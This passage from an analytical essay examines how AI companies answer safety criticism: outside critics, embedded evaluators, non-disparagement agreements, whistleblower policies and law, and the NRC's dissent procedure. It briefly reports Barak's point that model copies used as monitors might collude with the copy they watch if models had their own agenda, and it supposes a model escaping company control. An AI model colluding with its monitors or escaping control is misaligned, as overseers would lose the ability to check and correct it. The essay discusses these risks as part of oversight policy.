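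The team admitted that it should have collected two separate ratings, because people often agreed with one of Yudkowsky's statements but not with how much danger he thought it implied. It also said that these were its members' own opinions and not DeepMind's. That disclaimer doesn't affect the arguments, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what Google would do if the team became more worried. Pace thought it was good of the team to reply but doubted that a few researchers could meet his standard.

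In 2025, DeepMind published a paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Fortune (2025) reported that in the paper DeepMind criticised Anthropic for paying too little attention to training, oversight and security, and OpenAI for relying too heavily on alignment research. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called the paper an "admirable effort" but said that much more was needed. Pace's opponent had complained about such verdicts because critics can call any amount of safety work insufficient. Pace replied that a particular request can still be reasonable. Critics can avoid the problem by saying what would be enough.

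Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he knew of "no particularly compelling argument" that AI will by default have goals catastrophically different from humanity's. He granted that the existing arguments make this outcome plausible enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it.

A 2026 reply by Barak is more useful to critics because it gives them two things to look for. OpenAI uses copies of a model to monitor other copies. Barak wrote that, as a professor, he would never let a student supervise his twin's exam, but that this kind of monitoring works with current models because each copy does the task in its own instructions. If models had an agenda of their own, a hundred monitors might all collude with the copy they were watching. He said the situation could change if researchers found models pursuing the same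 long-term goals in every role, or if companies deployed a model as one entity that talks to everyone and remembers everything.

Altman shared a draft of OpenAI's plan with a critic before publication and received comments, according to *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, which the critic wrote. The critic thought Altman had changed some of the wording without engaging with the arguments. One reader was still impressed that Altman had asked for comments, and wished that factory farms would consult animal charities before opening.

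### Choosing what to answer

Even a willing company may be unable to answer every critic. If it receives 500 criticisms a year and a proper reply takes two days, answering them all would take 1,000 days of work, or a full-time job for four or five people. A large company could afford to hire them, but its chief executive could not write all the replies himself. Lack of time is therefore a good reason to leave most replies to specialists, as Pace's opponent wanted, but not to refuse the single debate that Pace asked for.

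The estimate may also be too low, because replies attract more replies, and employees who answer in public can face many critics at once. Habryka and Alfour discuss this problem in *Epistemic range of motion and LessWrong moderation*, after a disagreement over comments on a post by someone who worked at OpenAI at the time. One proposal is a list of the "hottest questions", so that a person with too many critics can answer what matters most. This would make it harder for a company to pick the weakest critic and ignore the rest. But popular questions aren't always the important ones, and a subtle mistake in a safety test might interest only a few specialists.

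A company could use four criteria to choose the rest, provided that it didn't abuse them.

| Criterion | What the company should ask | How it could abuse the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | If the critic is right, how bad is the harm, and how likely? | Counting only harm to itself |
| Specificity | Which test, decision or step in the reasoning does she dispute? | Demanding details that only insiders know |
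| Checkability | What would it take to find out? | Calling her claim uncheckable while it withholds the records |
| Novelty | Have we already answered this? | Saying "we've heard this before" when it has never replied |

The critic's objection that attackers ask more than once does well on all four, and the company could check it in a day. "The company is untrustworthy" is too vague to answer until the critic says which promise the company broke or which companies she is comparing it with. The argument that a superintelligent AI would seek power is hard to check and no longer new, but its stakes are so high that a company should answer it thoroughly once. After that, the company could refer critics to its answer and respond only to new points.

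A company might also want to sort critics by who they are. Suppose it receives 1,000 criticisms and can investigate 100 of them. One hundred come from people who are right 30 per cent of the time, and 900 come from people who are right 3 per cent of the time. If it investigates only the better group, it will find 30 real problems. If it chooses at random, it will find about six. (These figures are invented.)

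So a company can reasonably use a critic's record to decide what to look at first. But in this example, by ignoring 900 criticisms, the company would miss 27 real problems, almost half of the total, and it couldn't claim to have refuted the criticisms it ignored. It should also investigate a few of them each year, because otherwise it wouldn't notice when those critics improved, and newcomers could never build a record.

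A critic's funding is a much worse basis for sorting criticism than the critic's record. A company could guard against its dislike of particular critics by having someone remove the names before the first reading. It would then look up the critics' records only when their criticisms seemed equally strong.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some criticisms are hard to answer because only the company has the evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. They could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

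Outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody can test these procedures by questioning the model. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But readers don't need to trust Apollo to see that a test before release comes too late to prevent an accident during training.

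In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees will have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic staff can tell them almost anything except user data, legal information and details of the models' architecture. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic can ask it to black out only a few categories of information that the two organizations defined beforehand.

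This goes further than the safety policy Anthropic adopted earlier in the year. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, that policy required an independent review of a risk report only if the model was "highly capable" and Anthropic judged that it had "significantly redacted" the report.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator is harder to defend. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic itself says evaluators should be independent and hold no shares in the company. Accenture may still do honest work, but the drug trials give readers reason to want METR or a similar group to check the same systems.

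OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to sign. But he said the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a voluntary accord that AI companies had signed at the White House, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hoped the agreements were a step towards keeping it.

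Embedded evaluators can settle some disputes that outsiders can't. If a critic publishes one failed test out of 20, the evaluators could look at the other 19. If a former employee says that her colleagues deleted bad results, the evaluators could examine the records and question the colleagues. But they can do this only while the company lets them in, and their silence about a criticism may mean only that they never investigated it. They should therefore publish a list of what they couldn't examine, so that the company can't cite their presence as an answer to every criticism.

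Evaluators also can't answer for the company's decisions. Suppose METR found a 2 per cent chance that Anthropic's next model would escape the company's control. Somebody at Anthropic would still have to decide whether that was low enough to continue, and Pace would want that person to defend the decision in front of a critic.

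## How should an AI company handle safety criticism from its own staff?

Embedded evaluators can examine a company's records but may not know which ones to ask for, while employees often do. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the industry, says in its *Call on AI Companies* that many risks from AI are visible only to people inside the companies.

Employees also have more to lose than outside critics. The company pays their salaries, and its shares may make up much of their wealth. Those who criticise it may miss promotions, and the company can call them disgruntled if they leave.

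While an employee holds shares in the company, a warning that hurts it also costs her money. This gives her a motive to keep quiet, so her testimony is stronger if she speaks anyway. If the company later dismisses her, she may have a grudge. That would be a reason to check her account of what her colleagues did, but not her calculations, and it couldn't have influenced a warning she wrote before the quarrel began. If the company keeps a dated record of each internal warning, an honest critic can show that she didn't invent her concerns after leaving, and the company can show when a dishonest critic did.

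### Agreements not to criticise

In May 2024, news reports revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares or similar rights they had already earned. Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was changing its exit documents. In July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised workers who took concerns to federal regulators, and had made workers give up their right to whistleblower compensation.

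Agreements that bar former staff from criticising a company make it harder for outsiders to judge the company, even if it never enforces them. If everyone who leaves has signed one, they will probably keep quiet whether the company's safety work is good or bad, so their silence is almost no evidence of either. People who don't know about the agreements may still find that silence reassuring.

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

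1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by withholding vested equity.
2. They would provide a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.
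4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI replied by agreeing that "rigorous debate is crucial" and mentioning its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its board's safety committee. The hotline satisfied only part of the second principle, because it led to the company and not to a regulator or an independent organisation. The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, since an employee could decide that the other channels had failed and then publish secrets that help a competitor or an attacker. All four principles concern employees' ability to speak, and none would have obliged a company to reply.

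Anthropic had used non-disparagement agreements too. That summer Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on LessWrong that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic now recognised that using them routinely conflicted with its mission, had been removing them since 1 June, and wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".

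Another forum member called the last statement "a straightforward lie", saying the agreements plainly forbade any mention of their own existence. A former employee said their own agreement had been very explicit about this, but thought McCandlish might not have known. McCandlish then wrote that he wasn't claiming Anthropic had never offered a confidential agreement, only that everyone was now free to discuss theirs. If the former employee is right, "unclear" was a misleading description of at least one agreement. The exchange doesn't show that McCandlish meant to deceive anyone.

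One reader, who had founded a start-up, defended the original terms. The reader had got both the clause forbidding criticism and the clause keeping the agreement secret from templates by a leading investor and a leading law firm. Dismissed employees often don't fully know why they lost their jobs, the reader said, and a company that corrects them in public risks a lawsuit. Someone who refused Anthropic's terms would probably have lost only a few weeks' or months' extra pay, much less than people leaving OpenAI stood to lose. These are fair reasons for an ordinary company to want such a clause, and they make bad intent less likely. But the clause would silence accurate safety warnings as well as false stories about dismissals.

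In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its published rules for managing the risks of its models, Anthropic now promises that a non-disparagement clause in any agreement it offers won't stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. People could still disagree about what counts as a safety concern. If a former employee said that Anthropic's lobbyists had misled a legislator about a safety bill, the employee would probably consider that a safety concern, but the company might not.

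### What the present rules promise

According to AIWI, five of the six AI companies it examined had not published their whistleblowing policies by mid-2025. In January, OpenAI (2026) published its policy, which distinguishes misconduct, such as fraud or an intentional breach of company rules on AI, from an "AI Safety Concern", such as weak safeguards or a gap in testing.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two working days. An investigator then gathers documents and interviews the people involved, and the person who reported it normally gets an update within 30 days. If an employee escalates a safety concern, OpenAI conducts a review that it says is not a formal investigation. Its compliance staff consult experts to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may leave the decision alone, or refer the matter to senior leaders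 or a board committee. OpenAI promises to tell employees who report anonymously when the review has ended. It also warns that people can disagree in good faith and that some employees won't be satisfied.

This review is mostly about how OpenAI made the decision, but the right people might have had all the information and still reasoned badly. OpenAI could answer that employees should argue about the reasoning earlier, with colleagues who understand the subject, and that a compliance department would be a poor judge of a technical dispute. That is sensible as long as those colleagues respond. Often, an employee who escalates a concern has already found that colleagues didn't respond or gave a bad response.

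Anthropic has a procedure that covers only possible breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Staff can report these to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, record its findings and update the board every quarter. AIWI notes that Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published at the time.

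An Anthropic employee explained on LessWrong in 2024 how staff could report concerns anonymously. They could write to an outside platform, even from a personal device or after leaving the company, and use a random password to exchange messages. Reports went to McCandlish, then the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Daniela Amodei on the board. A reader pointed out that someone with a concern about Dario Amodei might not want to send it to his sister, Daniela. The employee thought that would be fine, but said they would suggest adding another director. Anthropic's policy now guarantees that at least one director will receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer, but it has no similar guarantee for reports about the chief executive.

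California's AI safety law, SB 53, gives employees rights that a company can't remove by changing its own policy. The section reproduced by FindLaw bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing "covered" employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company.

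According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the protection for warnings about danger covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it isn't clear exactly who that includes. Other employees are protected only when they report a breach of the law. The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* defines as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over a billion dollars of damage.

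The EU's whistleblower directive protects more kinds of people, including former employees, job applicants and contractors, but only when they report breaches of EU law. It also provides a limited version of the letter's fourth principle by protecting people who go to the press in some cases, for example if an authority failed to act in time or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

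| Rule | Who receives a report | Can it be anonymous? | What must the employee hear back? | What counts as retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy, for safety concerns | Compliance staff, directly or through a reporting line | Yes | That the review has ended | Any adverse action over a report, including isolating someone, but not "honest feedback or performance management" |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | Yes | Nothing specific | The policy forbids it without a definition |
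| SB 53 | The company, the attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, inside large developers | A monthly update on the investigation and any action | Punishing a covered employee for a protected report |
| EU directive | The organisation or a public authority | Each country decides whether organisations must accept such reports | What the organisation has done or plans to do, and on what grounds, normally within three months | Any act or omission at work that a report prompts and that causes unjustified harm |

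SB 53 also applies to Google, but LawAI notes that the law covers only people whose employment contracts are under California law. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so many of its researchers probably have no rights under SB 53.

Suppose the critic in the earlier example works for the company and reports that its testers sent each dangerous request to the model only once. OpenAI's compliance staff would ask whether the people approving the release knew this. If they did, the review could end there. At Anthropic, testing each request once would count as a breach only if the *Responsible Scaling Policy* or a plan made under it required repeated attempts. SB 53 would apply only if she were a covered employee with reason to believe that the model posed a catastrophic danger, and the monthly update wouldn't have to mention her arithmetic. EU law would require the company to give reasons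 for its response only if she had reported a breach of EU law. All four rules offer her some protection from punishment, but none guarantees that the company will tell her what happens when an attacker tries again.

The protection also varies in strength. In its commentary on OpenAI's policy, AIWI warns that internal company policies don't usually create rights a court will enforce. It also cites research that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and says reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. The 90 per cent figure is weak evidence of that added risk, because most people report internally first. AIWI says three-quarters of those who received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission had first tried to resolve the matter inside their organisations. If internal reporters make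 up most whistleblowers, they will make up most retaliation cases even if reporting internally is no more dangerous than going to a regulator.

### A procedure that requires an answer

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear reactors, gives its staff a right to more than protection. An employee who disagrees with an established technical, legal or policy position can file a Differing Professional Opinion. Under the directive of the NRC (2023), the process works like this:

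1. The employee first discusses the disagreement with her supervisor. If that doesn't resolve it, she submits her opinion on a form, and her managers must give her working time to prepare it. A manager can submit it for her if she wants confidentiality.
2. The official who runs the programme checks that the opinion is eligible and assigns it to the head of the appropriate office or region, or to a deputy, for a decision.
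3. The agency consults the employee in setting up a panel of staff who know the subject.
4. The panel reviews her concerns and reports its conclusions and recommendations.
5. The office head makes a decision and gives her the reasons for it. The agency's goal is to reach this point within 135 business days.
6. If the decision calls for changes, the office head assigns the work, sets dates for finishing it and tells her about any delay.
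7. She can appeal to the agency's top executive or to the commissioners, depending on the office. The first decision-maker must send them a statement on the points she contests, and they must give her a decision with reasons. The goal for an appeal is 77 business days.

Once the agency makes its final decision, the employee must do any work it assigns her as a result, even if she still disagrees. Managers may not count her use of the process against her in a performance appraisal. She can ask the agency to publish the records.

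A separate process covers documents that the agency is still preparing. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC*, an employee who refuses to endorse such a document can trigger a formal written response, and if that doesn't satisfy her, she can file a Differing Professional Opinion. The Union, a nonprofit, has long criticised the agency's safety record.

This procedure would have helped Timnit Gebru, who by her own account asked Google how to revise her paper and got no answer. The NRC doesn't have to agree with an employee, but it must explain why it disagrees, so the employee can check its reasoning for mistakes. The appeal matters because the office head who decides may be responsible for the position the employee disputes.

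Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making: 18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong*, describes a case in which staff used the process. An emergency diesel generator at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona exploded during a test, leaving one of the plant's reactors with only one such generator. The reactor's licence allowed it to run that way for ten days. The owner asked for up to 21 days and then up to 62, and the NRC approved both requests. One or more NRC staff members filed Differing Professional Opinions against the approvals, and a panel reviewed them. Lochbaum was unimpressed with the agency's reasoning.

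The case also shows how slow the process could be. Under the present goals, a decision could take 27 working weeks, and a 62-day permission would have expired long before then. However, the directive tells managers to act on any opinion that seems immediately important for public safety, and the 2023 revision introduced a faster route for some disagreements.

### How well the nuclear process works

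Many of the agency's staff have been afraid to use it. An inspector general's survey report from about 2016 found that employees worried about "potential negative consequences" if they used either formal process, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* gives figures from a 2015 survey:

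| Statement about the NRC | Share of employees |
|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up | 77% |
| I can raise any concern without fear of retaliation | 68% |
| The truth can travel up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 64% |
| I have heard of someone in the past year who met a negative reaction after raising a differing view | 20% |

The best-known evidence about people who had used the process is weaker than it sounds. Utility Dive reports that in a 2016 survey every response came from someone who felt excluded from work activities and passed over for advancement. But according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' article, "every response" could mean one person. The article also says that more than one user of the process had privately described bad consequences they reported in the agency's surveys, but readers can't verify this.

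The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* says that only 15 per cent of the Commission's staff would be willing to raise a safety concern through the formal Differing Professional Opinion process. Suppose five employees know about the same fault and each has an independent 15 per cent chance of filing one. The chance that at least one of them files is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 per cent. If each had a 68 per cent chance, it would be more than 99 per cent. A low filing rate is less alarming than it looks, because employees might tell a supervisor instead and never need the formal process. The organisation also accuses the Commission of a double standard, saying that the Commission has intervened at nuclear plants where a smaller share of workers reported fear of retaliation.

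The NRC later collected complaints from staff and drafted recommendations for the most common ones. The 2023 directive reflects some of that work, so the older surveys may overstate the current problem. The surveys also measure fear, not the quality of the agency's answers. To judge the answers, we would need to know how often the panels agreed with employees and how often later events proved the employees right.

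The NRC has also had trouble with secrecy agreements. Its inspector general found that some lacked the wording federal law requires to tell people they keep their right to report wrongdoing. In December 2024 the agency emailed 1,379 employees to explain that right, according to the inspector general's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Anti-Gag Clauses*.

Some people think the formal processes take too much of the NRC's time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that promotes nuclear energy, said the NRC should hear differing views "without consuming disproportionate resources". An AI company would have the same worry and less time. On the NRC's timetable, a decision and an appeal could take 212 business days. The company might have released and replaced the disputed model by then.

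An AI company could set different deadlines for different disputes. An employee who objects that a test made only one attempt needs an answer before the launch, and the company can rerun the test in a day. Two engineers who didn't design the test could write a page explaining whether repeated attempts change the result. If she disagreed with them, a director could decide before the launch. A dispute about whether superintelligent AI will seek power could take months, since no single launch depends on it.

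The surveys suggest that the company should also check what happens to people who use the process. It could compare their pay, promotions and departures with those of similar colleagues over the next few years, and have an outside evaluator verify the comparison. If it promoted 30 per cent of similar colleagues but 10 per cent of its critics, a rule against retaliation probably wouldn't reassure staff. The company would need enough cases to rule out chance, and would have to allow for the possibility that people whose careers are already going badly complain more.

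### Dissent in public

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 open letter that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. The endorsements are welcome, but they make the letter a poor test of how the companies treat dissent, because a company has little reason to punish employees for signing something it supports. OpenAI employee Joshua Achiam's criticism of the company's subpoenas was a harder test, because OpenAI defended them and he thought he might be risking his career.

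Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. His colleague Evan Hubinger addressed the warning itself by publicly agreeing with it, which made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. But Hubinger was giving only his own opinion. An answer from Anthropic would also have to explain why the company continues to build AI if the danger is that great.

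Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, tried to answer that question for himself before he left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, where he would help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He said in a public post that the technology Anthropic builds has a "double-digit" chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He thought neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

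He then listed objections to taking the job. The first was that Anthropic might do more harm than good by speeding up the race to build AI. Carlsmith thought the company's benefits probably outweighed that harm, because an AI company can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as sharing evidence of danger and showing that good safety practices are feasible. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, but he didn't regard the question as decisive, because he thought someone could do good work at a company that was harmful overall.

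Another objection was that people worried about AI should try to slow or stop its development, and that they can do this better from outside. Carlsmith supports slowing it, but thinks someone must also learn how to make AI safe, since that is what the extra time would be for. He had less to say against the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety, and accepted that this was a real downside that he was adding to by joining.

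He also worried that the job might affect his judgment, both because he would work among people who share a view and because he might receive a high salary or shares. He planned to keep talking to people who disagree with Anthropic, and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose value. He was concerned that people would take his decision as an endorsement, so he said that he was more worried about misaligned AI than the typical Anthropic employee and that he might have pushed harder for regulation. He didn't promise to defend the company, or to object every time he disagreed with it.

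He had settled in advance what he could publish. Anthropic must approve anything he writes specifically about his work there. He can write freely about AI in general if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he will informally update the company's communications staff on his plans. He admitted that social pressure could still influence him, and said that being unable to write as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

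That is more freedom than many employers allow, and Anthropic has legitimate secrets to protect. Still, he needs approval to publish on the subject he will know best. If he came to think the company was designing Claude's character badly, he could tell his colleagues, but he would need Anthropic's permission to publish his reasons while he worked there.
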